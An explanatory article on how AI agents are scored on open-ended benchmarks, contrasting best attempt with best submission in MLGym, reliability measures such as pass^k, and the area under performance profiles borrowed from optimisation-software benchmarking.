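# Best attempt, best submission and performance profiles: telling what an AI agent can reach from what it delivers

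## What is recorded when an agent works: attempts, submissions and repeated runs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as editing files and running programs, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the outcome. On many tasks, the outcome is either right or wrong. On open-ended tasks, such as making a classifier more accurate or a program faster, the score is a number that can nearly always be improved, and an agent usually produces several solutions of different quality before it submits one. Evaluators can therefore record both the best score the agent reached and the score of the solution it submitted. Some benchmarks report both scores and summarize each across all tasks as the area under a performance profile, a curve that shows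 the share of tasks on which a method comes within a chosen factor of the best method.

### From the first step to the submission

*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, includes image classification on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Agents start with a program that labels 49.7% of the test pictures correctly. An agent might read the program, change the design of the network, train it, run the scoring script and get, say, 0.70. It then adjusts the training schedule and gets 0.82, and after another change it gets 0.78. When the agent stops or runs out of time, one version of the program becomes its submission.

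A run is one independent try at the task, from the first step to the end. An attempt is any intermediate solution within a run that receives a valid score. The submission is the solution that counts as the run's final answer, whether the agent hands it in or the software takes it automatically when the run ends. The field does not use these terms consistently, and "attempt" causes the most confusion. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, uses "trial" for a whole run and describes it as an attempt at a task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses "sample" for a whole run. A "best of four attempts" can therefore mean the best of four solutions from one run or the best of four runs, and the two are not comparable.

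An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory, limits and a way to submit. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together. The harness matters for the difference between attempts and submissions because it determines whether the agent can check its score before the end, whether old versions survive, and what happens at the deadline. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of algorithm design, instructs agents to keep the best trustworthy candidate as a fallback while exploring other directions, and to run the submission script as their last action. If the deadline arrives first, the harness captures the work as it stands, but only as a means of recovery.

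Real runs contain many more steps than the sketch above. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) covers 1,338 runs in which agents had to improve a language model by training it further. On average, an agent trained a model 3.82 times and ran 13.80 evaluations per run. In one run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the coding agent Claude Code trained four successive versions and raised the score from 0.10 to 0.65 within four hours, then kept changing the learning rate and the data. When a log contains a dozen or more scores, the last is not necessarily the highest.

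### Four runs of one agent

Suppose an agent works on the classifier four times, each time from scratch, and the same script scores its attempts and submission. The scores are invented.

| Run | Attempt scores | Best attempt | Submission | Within-run loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.82, 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.60, 0.90, 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
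| D | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.76 | invalid, counted at 0.50 | 0.26 |

In run A, the agent submits its latest version although an earlier one was better. In run C, the agent finds the best solution of any run, then spoils it with one more experiment. In run D, the submission is missing a file, so the evaluators give it the baseline score of 0.50, which is the score of the unmodified starting program. Within-run loss is the difference between the score of a run's best attempt and the score of its submission.

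Four summary figures follow from the table:

- Best attempt@4, the highest score of any attempt in the four runs, is 0.90.
- Best submission@4, the highest score among the four submissions, is 0.78.
- The mean of the runs' best attempts is (0.82 + 0.74 + 0.90 + 0.76) / 4 = 0.805.
- The mean submission is (0.78 + 0.74 + 0.55 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.6425.

The agent's best attempt, in run C, scored 0.90, while its submissions averaged 0.6425, a drop of 0.2575. The mean of the four runs' best attempts, 0.805, divides this drop into two parts. The first, 0.90 − 0.805 = 0.095, is due to between-run spread, the variation in results when the same agent repeats the same task. The second, 0.805 − 0.6425 = 0.1625, is the average of the four within-run losses in the table. A harness that always submitted the highest-scoring attempt from each run would remove the second part but not the first.

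The difference between 0.90 and the mean submission can also be divided at best submission@4, which gives parts of 0.12 and 0.1375. But the 0.12 is the difference between an attempt from run C and a submission from run A, so it isn't the loss of any single run. Run C lost 0.35 and run A lost 0.04. This is a reason to be careful with benchmarks that publish only the best attempt and the best submission, because the gap between them can be small even when individual runs lose a lot.

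How evaluators treat run D is also a convention. If they count its invalid submission as zero, the mean submission is 0.5175; if they leave the run out, it is 0.69. Best submission@4 is 0.78 either way.

### How large the within-run loss is in practice

*InferenceBench* (2026) gives agents two hours to tune a server that runs a language model, and grades the server as it stands at the end. Rescoring each run on the best valid configuration measured at any point raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.89 to 7.77 and GPT-5.5 from 4.22 to 6.81 (in units of 10^10 on the benchmark's utility scale), which moved Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.5.

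By contrast, *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports that the version an agent submits scores on average less than 2 points below the agent's best.

Part of the explanation is probably what survives until the end of a run. A server has one current state, and each experiment overwrites it. In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, agents choose training data for a fixed model, every round leaves a saved copy of the trained model, and the agent picks one copy at the end. Of 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 finished on a lower-scoring attempt and 5 only got back to the same score. These counts describe the last attempt rather than the submission, so they don't show within-run loss. In the 12 settings where Meng and colleagues checked the choice, the agent had picked a copy with the best score it had observed, so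 the submissions lost nothing by that score.

The rule for which step counts as final can favor one kind of method over another. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) compares language-model agents with conventional software for tuning the settings of a training program. The conventional methods do much worse when scored on their last step instead of their best step so far, by 0.273 to 0.411 on the benchmark's scale, and the ranking changes. Such software normally returns the best configuration it has found, so scoring its last step understates how well it does in ordinary use.

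### Why the best submission does not measure reliability

Unlike best attempt@4, best submission@4 counts only what the agent delivered, but it is still a maximum over runs. If the submissions from runs B, C and D were replaced by three failures at 0.50 each, best submission@4 would remain 0.78 while the mean submission would drop to 0.57. Ranked by best submission@4, this agent would still place above one that submitted 0.77 in all four runs.

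A maximum also rises with the number of runs, even when the agent stays the same. Best submission@k, averaged over every way of picking k of the four runs in the table, is 0.6425 for k = 1, 0.728 for k = 2, 0.77 for k = 3 and 0.78 for k = 4. Scores with different values of k therefore don't belong in the same ranking.

Reliability is how consistently the agent delivers an adequate result across runs, where "adequate" means scoring above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, all four runs in the example produced an adequate solution at some stage, but only two delivered one. With a threshold of 0.80, two runs produced an adequate solution and neither delivered it.

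Once a passing score is set, each run either succeeds or fails, and two standard measures apply. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. In Anthropic's illustration, an agent that succeeds in three out of four runs has a pass^3 of about 42%. Best submission@k is closely related to pass@k. The equivalent of pass^k for graded scores would be the worst submission, 0.50 in the example, which benchmarks rarely report.

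Current models can solve far more tasks at least once than they solve every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs of each. Kimi-K3 solved the most tasks at least once, 93.89%, but solved only 17.60% every time. Claude Opus 5 solved the most every time, 47.53%. *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses pass@3 to measure capability and pass^3 to measure reliability on coding tasks, and its pass@3 scores are two to three times as high as its pass^3 scores.

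An agent's overall score can stay fairly stable across repeated runs while its results on individual tasks vary much more. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs faster, repeating the whole benchmark shifts an agent's score by 0.6 to 3.9 points, while its result on the same task varies by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. High and low results on different tasks cancel out in the overall score, so it understates the variation that a person with only one program to speed up would see.

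Some researchers define reliability more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into consistency over repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm a failure causes. Across 15 models, they find that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. They measure the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. This equals 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The measure is deliberately independent of accuracy, so a user also needs to know how often the agent succeeds.

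### Who needs which number

Someone judging what a system could do wants to know its ceiling, the best result it can reach with a given harness, time limit and amount of computing power. Best attempt@4 is the natural evidence, and in the example it shows a ceiling of at least 0.90. A fifth run might score higher, and so might the same four runs with a fault in the evaluation software fixed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that bugs can keep an agent from solving tasks it is able to solve.

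When scores are noisy, for instance because they depend on a test's random seed, the highest of many tends to be a lucky one. The agents in *Athanor* (2026), a system for research on training language models, found this in their own records and evaluated 23 of their best candidates again; for 19 of them, the first score had been too high. In Meng and colleagues' work, one saved model scored 64% while the agent was choosing and 52% in the official evaluation, though other models' scores rose. An observed maximum is a safe lower bound on the agent's ceiling only after someone has measured that solution again.

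The maximum also matters most in a search for discoveries, where one good find makes up for the failures. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) takes this position openly and uses its benchmark to look for new insights rather than to produce a ranking. On one of its problems, the gain depended on rewriting the training objective in an unobvious way. Claude Opus 4.6 found this in two of four runs, so a single run would have had an even chance of missing it.

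A person who will use whatever the agent hands in needs to know the mean submission score, and also pass^k if the job recurs and each failure has serious consequences. The best attempt is useful to that person only if the harness saves and returns it. Milletarì and Kundu point out that users want the task done without having to ask repeatedly, and that retries on long tasks take time and money.

Best submission@k describes a third situation, in which a user can pay for k runs and then tell which result is best. Telling which is best is the harder part. With eight tries at each task in *OWE-Bench*, picking the try that scored best on the development cases, which the agent can see, gained 6.4 points on the hidden cases over picking at random. That was about half the gain from a perfect choice in hindsight.

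## MLGym: best attempt and best submission over four runs

The names "best attempt" and "best submission" come from MLGym, the benchmark with the CIFAR-10 task. Nathani and colleagues published it in February 2025 with results for five models from 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Newer models have long replaced all five, but the benchmark is still worth examining in detail because its tables give both measures for every model on every task.

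The 13 tasks include predicting house prices, classifying two sets of small pictures, writing captions for photographs (MS-COCO), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and training a small language model. In three others, a program learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to find its way through a maze, drive a car up a hill or play the arcade game Breakout. In three more, the agent writes a strategy for a repeated game against a fixed opponent. In the last, it speeds up a solver for 3-SAT, a standard kind of logic puzzle. Every task has a baseline score for the agent to beat. Each model made four runs at each task, 260 in total. All the runs used the same harness, adapted from SWE-agent, a harness for programming work.

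### The validate and submit commands

An MLGym agent issues one command per step. Most commands open, edit or run files, but two produce official scores. The "validate" command runs the task's scoring script on the current solution and returns its score on the test set. The agent can use it any number of times before submitting. The "submit" command runs the same script, logs the final score and ends the run. If the agent hasn't submitted after 50 steps, the harness submits the code in its current state.

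The "validate" scores go into best attempt@4, and the final scores go into best submission@4, whether the agent submitted or the harness did so automatically.

Both commands use the same test set, so an agent chooses its solution using the test scores, which biases the result upward. On many benchmarks, an agent can submit the wrong version because it misjudged the quality of its versions. In MLGym, an agent that validates each version knows almost exactly what each would score, so misjudgment doesn't explain a submission much worse than its best attempt. Instead, the agent overwrote the better version, forgot about it, damaged the submission file, or ran out of steps or money in the middle of an experiment.

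### Where the two records differ

Five models and 13 tasks make 65 pairs. Llama 3.1 produced no valid solution on language modeling in any run, and neither did GPT-4o on Breakout. The published best-attempt and best-submission scores are identical for 37 of the remaining 63 pairs and differ for 26.

In 19 of the 26 cases where the two differ, the best submission falls short of the best attempt by less than 5%, and some of these gaps may be due to chance. Twelve of the 19 occur in the games and in 3-SAT, where the same code can score slightly differently each time because the games' opponents make random choices and the 3-SAT score is a measured running time. The highest of several "validate" scores will therefore tend to beat the single score at submission, even if the agent changed nothing in between. This could easily explain o1-preview's drop from 1.444 to 1.439 in the game Battle of the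 Sexes.

Seven differences are larger than 5%:

| Model | Task | Baseline | Best attempt@4 | Best submission@4 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Blotto | −0.248 | 0.576 | 0.228 | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MS-COCO | 0.279 | 0.298 | 0.125 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Breakout | 48.8 | 35.0 | 17.7 | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Blotto | −0.248 | 0.249 | 0.088 | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Meta Maze | 15.7 | 27.9 | 22.9 | 18% |
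| Gemini 1.5 Pro | CIFAR-10 | 0.497 | 0.840 | 0.758 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | MS-COCO | 0.279 | 0.176 | 0.111 | 37% |

The most serious loss is probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on MS-COCO, where the score (BLEU) measures how closely the captions match those written by people. The agent's best attempt in four runs scored 0.298, above the baseline. Its best submission scored 0.125, less than half of what it would have got by submitting the baseline program's output unchanged. This is the only one of the 63 pairs in which the best attempt beats the baseline and the best submission doesn't.

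Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Breakout result looks almost as bad but matters less, because its best attempt and best submission both scored below the baseline, so it had no attempt worth keeping. The same is true of GPT-4o's captioning result.

Percentages of the score can also mislead for Blotto, a game in which two players divide their troops among several battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins. The average reward can be negative, so the percentage depends on where zero lies. Measured from the baseline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 0.824 in its best attempt and 0.476 in its best submission, so it kept 58% of the gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept 68%, so its loss is smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by this measure, though larger as a percentage of the score. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept 59% of its gain on Meta Maze and 76% on CIFAR-10.

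As in the earlier example, the best attempt and the best submission may come from different runs. The run with the best attempt still lost at least the difference between the two, because its own submission was no better than the best of the four. The run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.576 on Blotto therefore lost at least 0.348.

The leading model also differs between best attempt and best submission on five of the 13 tasks. On Blotto, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads on best attempt and o1-preview on best submission, though o1-preview's two scores are nearly the same (0.248 and 0.247). On MS-COCO, the lead changes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1. The other three changes, in Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3-SAT, involve differences of about 2% or less, so they could be noise. Across all tasks together, o1-preview ranks first on both measures.

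### Runs that ended in an error

Nathani and colleagues also examined how 220 runs on 11 of the tasks ended. Of the errors that terminated runs, 75% were evaluation errors, which usually mean that the submission file was missing or had the wrong format when the agent submitted or reached its last step. Other errors included exceeding the cost limit, exceeding the amount of text the model can take in, and formatting a command incorrectly.

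The analysis counts a run that ends in an error as failed if none of its solutions received a valid score. If at least one did, the run counts as incomplete, even if that score didn't beat the baseline.

A failed run contributes nothing to the best attempt or the best submission. An incomplete run, such as run D in the earlier example, contributes its "validate" scores to the best attempt, but its final state may be impossible to score.

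GPT-4o had the most failed runs. It also took the fewest actions, because it ran into errors or submitted too early; some submissions in the data came as early as step 5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a high failure rate despite being one of the best models overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro never submitted an invalid solution, but it hit the cost limit more often than any other model, even though it was the cheapest to run.

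Gemini 1.5 Pro's record suggests that its three large drops may have come from running out of money during an experiment. When that happens, the harness evaluates the half-finished state, even if an earlier version was better. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't break down losses by how the run ended. The analysis also provides little information about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's captions, because it probably leaves out MS-COCO. It covers only 11 tasks, as do the paper's task-by-task rankings, which omit MS-COCO and MNLI.

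Language modeling and the three reinforcement learning tasks had the highest failure rates. Every run of every model produced a valid submission on the Prisoner's Dilemma and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

### Does the best submission show consistency?

Nathani and colleagues interpret the area score for best submissions as a model's "ability to consistently submit its best attempt as the final solution", which they say requires the agent to keep track of its best attempt and recover from later mistakes. They take the score for best attempts to indicate the ceiling of the model's performance.

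The word "consistently" is too strong, because best submission@4 is still a maximum over runs. Suppose an agent finds the same excellent solution in every run but submits it only half the time. The chance that it submits the solution at least once in four runs is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and best submission@4 would then equal best attempt@4. The chance that it submits the solution in all four runs is only about 6%.

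A large difference between the best attempt and the best submission proves that at least one run lost a good solution. In the 37 pairs where the two scores are identical, it is certain only that at least one of the four runs lost nothing.

The results for o1-preview illustrate the point. Its best submission is never more than about 2% below its best attempt on any task, which on the proposed reading would make it the most consistent of the five. Yet the failure analysis finds that a high number of its runs were incomplete. It always had at least one valid solution for each task, and with four runs to choose from, that was enough. (The paper also credits o1-preview with one of the best completion rates, which makes sense only if "completion" there means not having failed outright.)

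Equal best-attempt and best-submission scores don't show that an agent remembers its best attempt, either. The scores also match if the agent validates once and submits straight away, or if its last experiment happens to be its best. The more an agent tries after finding its best solution, the more chances it has to spoil it. The counts fit this explanation, but five models are too few to confirm it. Among the best-performing models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview took the most actions per run, and their two scores differ on seven and six tasks respectively. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro took fewer actions, and their scores differ on four tasks each.

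Testing consistency requires the best attempt and the submission from each run. Two natural measures are the average gap between their scores within a run and the share of runs that submitted their best attempt. The published tables contain only the maxima over four runs, so neither measure can be calculated from them.

Even the maxima may slightly favor o1-preview. It allowed only a temperature of 1, while four other models ran at temperature 0, where a model nearly always chooses its most probable next word. More random choices tend to make runs differ more, which tends to raise the maximum over four runs. Without the scores of individual runs, it is impossible to tell how large this effect was, or whether there was one.

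### How the harness contributes to the loss

The second difficulty with the claim is that it attributes the loss to the model. In these experiments, the harness showed the model only the five most recent interactions, each a command and its result. One round of editing, training and validating takes at least three steps, so after two more rounds the model can no longer see an earlier version's score or the commands that produced it. A run of 50 steps has room for many rounds.

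MLGym includes a memory tool that lets the agent store important results and settings and look them up later. Nathani and colleagues report that agents with this tool could retrieve their best training configuration and continue from there, and that an agent without it can end up "effectively forgetting older experiments". They support this with two example runs instead of a comparison of scores. All the published results come from agents without the tool, so by the researchers' own account, those agents may have forgotten earlier experiments.

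The agents could run any ordinary shell command, so they could have copied each good version to another folder or written the scores to a file. Someone testing whether a model takes such precautions unprompted might even prefer a harness that doesn't help. The system prompt included instructions to aim for the best possible score and to submit a working solution when few steps remained, but no advice to save the best version and no warning that the harness would submit the last state automatically.

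The loss therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the paper defines each method it compares as a model together with its harness. All five models used the same harness, so the comparison between them is fair for that harness, but it doesn't show how much each would lose in another. The memory tool, for example, might greatly improve a model that depends heavily on its recent context and might not improve one that already saves copies.

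Some newer harnesses state the grading rule in the agent's instructions. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) runs agents on tasks from *MLS-Bench* (2026), a more recent collection of machine-learning research problems. It instructs agents to keep their best version in the workspace, because the final state is what gets graded, and to run the submission script after every meaningful change. That script returns a score and lets the run continue, so it works like MLGym's "validate" command, not its "submit" command. A "submission" in this harness is therefore equivalent to an attempt in MLGym.

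In some other setups, a run's best attempt can hardly differ from its submission because the run gets only one official score. *MLS-Bench*, for example, gives ten of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, eight actions and a single test call per task.

### Results for later models

The MLGym paper has not been revised since it was published on 20 February 2025. Few results exist for newer models. The most detailed are in *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026), but they cover small open-weight models, not current frontier models. *ML-AutoResearch* also includes GPT-5 in its comparison, but only in charts.

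Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 generate 555 machine-learning tasks and attempt them many times. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the successful runs, and tested the models before and after training on all 13 MLGym tasks, three times each. The area score rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% for the three sizes.

Much of the improvement comes from producing valid solutions more often. Adding up the counts in the paper gives 38 valid runs out of 39 for the 8-billion model after training, up from 21, and 38 for the 14-billion model, up from 29. Scores did not always improve. On Breakout, the 14-billion model produced three valid runs both before and after training, but its average score fell from 48.1 to 39.8. The errors that remained after training were mainly faults in the submission format, the same kind of problem that was most common among the 2024 models.

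These results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Cai and colleagues score each run by the best of its several submissions, which MLGym would call the best attempt, and their tables don't report the solution an agent finally hands in. They then average over three runs, whereas the 2025 tables take the maximum of four. The conditions may also have differed, since the trained models reach about 4.92 in language modeling, where lower is better, which is worse than the original baseline of 4.673.

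Scores also depend on how invalid runs are counted, even within the same paper. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model produced one valid CIFAR-10 run out of three. One table gives its accuracy as 0.243, which is the average when the two invalid runs count as zero, and another gives 0.730, which is the accuracy of the valid run alone. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on Meta Maze appears as both 8.3 and 25.0 for the same reason.

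A few of the scores are hard to believe. After training, the 14-billion model has an average CIFAR-10 accuracy of 0.667 from two valid runs and one invalid run counted as zero. This is possible only if both valid runs labeled every test picture correctly. The best agent of 2024 reached 0.895. On MS-COCO, the model's average of 0.760 and standard deviation of 0.416 require two runs with a perfect score of 1.0, which would mean that their captions matched the human ones word for word. It seems more likely that the agent found the answers in the data, or that the scoring was faulty, than that the agent was this skilled. Such errors especially affect a maximum, because a single false 1.0 among four runs would become the best attempt, and also the best submission if the agent submitted it.

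## Performance profiles: from optimisation solvers to a single area score

MLGym's tasks are scored on different scales. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, a Breakout score can pass 40, and the 3-SAT score is a running time, so an average of the raw scores would mean very little. Nathani and colleagues instead summarize each model's results as the area under a performance profile (AUP). Performance profiles come from numerical optimization, where researchers had the same difficulty with software that solves mathematical problems.

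### What was wrong with averages and ranks

An optimisation solver is a program that searches for values of many variables to make some quantity as small or as large as possible, subject to constraints. Solvers have different strengths, and their running times on the same problem can differ by a factor of a thousand. Dolan and Moré's *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002) begins with the ways researchers had been summarising large tables of these times to judge which solver was best.

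The simplest way to compare solvers was to add up or average their times, but a few hard problems then dominate the result. Suppose one solver takes 1 second on each of nine problems and 1,000 seconds on a tenth, while another takes 10 seconds on each of the nine and 900 on the tenth. The totals are 1,009 and 990 seconds, so the second solver comes out ahead although it is ten times slower on nine of the ten problems.

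Averages also can't account for failures directly. Researchers can drop every problem that any solver failed on, but then the most robust solvers get no credit for succeeding where others didn't. If they enter a penalty time for each failure instead, they have to choose the penalty.

Counting how often each solver comes first, second or third avoids both problems but doesn't show how large the differences are. A solver 1% slower than the winner and one 50 times slower can both come second. Medians and quartiles keep some of this information, but Dolan and Moré found that the values could jump from one quartile to the next.

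They took their solution from earlier work by Billups, Dirkse and Ferris, who divided each solver's time by the best time on the same problem. This ratio makes results on easy and hard problems comparable. A solver was "competitive" on a problem if its ratio was at most 2, and "very competitive" if it was at most 4/3. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so a performance profile plots the result for every possible cut-off instead.

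### The ratio and the curve

Let t(p, s) be the time that solver s needs on problem p. The performance ratio is

r(p, s) = t(p, s) / (the smallest time of any compared solver on p).

The fastest solver on a problem has a ratio of 1, and one that takes three times as long has a ratio of 3. The performance profile of solver s is the share of problems on which its ratio is at most τ:

ρ(τ) = (number of problems with r(p, s) ≤ τ) / (number of problems).

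The profile is a step function of τ that never decreases. Its value at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the solver is the fastest, including ties. When a solver fails on a problem, Dolan and Moré set its ratio to r_M, a number larger than any successful solver's ratio. Just below r_M, the curve is flat, and its height is the share of problems the solver can solve. The choice of r_M doesn't change the curve below r_M, so failures stay in the data without a subjective penalty.

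Curves that cross show a trade-off between speed and robustness. Dolan and Moré ran four solvers (LOQO, MINOS, SNOPT and LANCELOT) on 11 applications in optimal control and parameter estimation, each in four versions, and stopped any solver after an hour. LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of the problems. LOQO and MINOS each solved about 70% within four times the best time, so either would suit someone who can accept that delay. MINOS reached 75% within 4.3 times the best time, compared with 12.6 for SNOPT and 13.9 for LOQO. SNOPT had fewer wins than either, but it solved the most problems, over 90%, once the limit exceeded about 40 times the best time. LOQO, MINOS and SNOPT are therefore each the best choice for some purpose, but a table of wins would have shown only LOQO's advantage.

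On the full test set of 17 applications, LOQO's curve lies above the others everywhere, which means that for any factor τ, it solved more problems within τ times the fastest solver's time than any other solver did. It was fastest on only about 58% of the problems and solved about 87%. The comparison favored LOQO in one respect, because it uses second derivatives while MINOS and SNOPT use only first derivatives. The larger test set also contained more of the problems for which those two were not designed.

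### How much a single task can matter

The profile is stable in two ways that averages are not. If the results on one of the n problems change, however drastically, no solver's curve moves up or down by more than 1/n at any point, because each problem is only one of the n counted. If all of a solver's ratios change by at most ε each, the area between its old and new curves is at most ε (Theorem 2.1 in the paper).

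Both guarantees are weaker than they look when applied to machine learning benchmarks. The bound of 1/n is small for a test set of hundreds of problems, but with ten tasks it allows the height of the curve to shift by 0.1. *Best Practices for Comparing Optimization Algorithms* (Beiranvand, Hare and Lucet, 2017) would call a test with only a few problems a case study, and recommends at least 20 problems for a benchmark, while MLGym has 13.

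The theorem assumes small changes in the ratios, but a small change in the results can change the ratios a lot. If the best error on a task falls from 0.002 to 0.001, every other method's ratio on that task doubles.

### From the curve to the area

A plot with 13 or 24 step curves is hard to read, and a leaderboard needs one number per method. The area under each method's curve provides that number and is quite a simple quantity.

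Take one task on which a method has the ratio r. The task adds nothing to the curve to the left of r and 1/n to its height from r onward. Up to a limit T, it therefore adds a strip of height 1/n and width T − r. Adding the strips for all n tasks gives

area from 1 to T = T − (mean ratio),

provided that T is at least as large as every ratio. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the same argument gives

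area from 0 to log T = log T − (mean of log r).

The mean of the logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n ratios). Ranking methods by the full area is therefore the same as ranking them by their average ratio, lowest first, using the arithmetic mean if the axis is linear and the geometric mean if it is logarithmic. The profile was meant to replace averages, but ranking by its area uses an average again, though of ratios instead of seconds.

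A single area score also loses the shape of the curve. Suppose one method has ratios of 1 and 5 on two tasks and another has 3 and 3. Both have a mean ratio of 3 and the same linear area, but the first is the best available on one task and poor on the other, while the second is never best and never worse than three times the best. Someone choosing between LOQO and SNOPT would want to know about this difference, which the area doesn't show.

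The area also depends on the limit T. A task whose ratio is T or more adds nothing to the area, and neither does a failure. The value assigned to failures was harmless in the original plots, but in an area it sets the penalty, so the choice of T determines how many slow successes lose as much area as one failure. On a linear axis, a failure loses as much area as three tasks solved in twice the best time when T = 4, and as much as 99 of them when T = 100.

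### Why adding a method can reverse the order of two others

A ratio compares a method only with the best method on each task, so removing one method can reverse the order of two others' curves. Gould and Scott (2016) showed this in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, using their own tests of three solvers on 207 least-squares problems. The solver ma97 was the fastest on 59% of the problems and diag on 34%, while the curve for mi35 lay below both others for every factor up to 5. When Gould and Scott removed ma97 and redrew the curves, mi35 was ahead of diag for every factor up to 10.

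Neither mi35 nor diag had changed. With ma97 present, mi35 was often second but far behind ma97, and a distant second place does little to raise a method's curve. Gould and Scott conclude that a profile reliably shows which method is most likely to be within a given factor of the best, but that the order of the other curves isn't a ranking.

The area has the same problem. Suppose methods A and B have the following results on two tasks, where lower is better, and a third method, C, is added later. Each area covers the range from 1 to 10 on a linear axis.

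| Method | Costs | Mean ratio, A and B only | Area | Mean ratio with C | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20 | 1.33 | 8.67 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 20, 12 | 1.50 | 8.50 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 10, 2 | | | 1.0 | 9.0 |

A leads at first because it is twice as fast as B on the first task, while B is only 1.67 times as fast as A on the second. Then C solves the second task in 2 units of time. This raises A's ratio there to 10 and B's to 6, and the difference of 4 outweighs the difference of 1 on the first task. B now leads A, although neither has run again, because C's result has in effect given the second task six times its former weight.

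This reversal disappears if the limit T is below 7. A then stays ahead, because most of the difference between 6 and 10 lies beyond the limit. The order of A and B therefore depends on a third method and on the limit the evaluators choose.

On the full logarithmic axis, A leads B both with and without C. The mean base-10 log ratio is 0.111 for A and 0.151 for B without C, and 0.500 and 0.540 with C, so the gap is 0.040 in both cases. The gap doesn't change because log r is the log of the method's own cost minus the log of the best cost, and the second term is the same for every method, so it cancels when two methods are compared. The comparison therefore depends only on their geometric mean costs, which are 14.1 for A and 15.5 for B.

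The cancellation holds only if the axis extends far enough to include every ratio. If C's costs had been 1 and 12 and the log axis stopped at a ratio of 10, A's ratio on the first task would be 10 and B's would be 20, so both would score zero on it. A would lose its advantage on that task while B kept its advantage on the second, so B would lead. A logarithmic axis with a low limit can therefore reverse a ranking, as a linear one can.

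Gould and Scott also constructed a small example with five problems. One solver is steady but never the fastest, an erratic one is fastest on one problem, and a third is fastest on the other four. With a linear axis, a limit of 4 and the area scaled to a maximum of 1, the steady solver scores 0.45 and the erratic one 0.47. Removing the strongest solver reverses their order, raising the steady solver's score to 0.90 and the erratic one's to 0.56.

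Their remedy is to remove the best method, redraw the profiles to find the second best, and continue until two methods are left. Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam (2018), in *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, consider this impractical for many solvers and instead average each solver's successive profiles into a single curve. Averaging reduces the dependence on the best method but doesn't remove it. For the table above, with C removed in the second round, A's average area is 6.58 and B's is 7.25, so B still leads. A profile of A and B alone is a more direct way to tell whether A is better than B.

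Another option is to drop the reference. Beiranvand and colleagues describe data profiles, which plot the share of problems a solver completes within a fixed budget, such as a number of function evaluations. A solver's data profile doesn't depend on which other solvers are in the comparison. But it requires a definition of "completed", and if a task's score can always be improved, somebody has to choose the target.

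### The AutoML Decathlon: a logarithmic scale without a cut-off

The same review warns that profiles of running time are inappropriate when every method gets a fixed budget, since all methods then take the same time. Most machine-learning competitions and agent benchmarks fix the budget this way, so the ratio must compare the quality of the results instead.

The 2022 AutoML Decathlon did so. Participants wrote programs that build a model for a new dataset without human help, and the organizers ran the programs on ten hidden tasks, from recognizing spoken digits to simulating shallow water. *AutoML Decathlon* (Roberts, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also calls its score AUP. It expresses each task's result as an error, divides it by the lowest error of any entry, and takes the area on a log₁₀ axis up to the largest ratio that occurred. No result falls outside that limit, so the identity above applies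 exactly.

It reproduces the published scores. The largest ratio in the final was 9.2 million, whose logarithm is 6.96. The winner, Team TrueFit, had a mean log ratio of 0.38, and 6.96 − 0.38 = 6.58, its leaderboard score.

The full logarithmic scale also kept the order stable. After the competition, the organizers added two existing tools, DASH and AutoGluon, which set new best results on two tasks. By the identity, this should lower every other entry's score by about 0.006 and change nothing else. On the published leaderboard, the third-placed team's score drops from 6.44 to 6.43, the other four scores in the top five are the same to two decimals, and the order of all five is unchanged.

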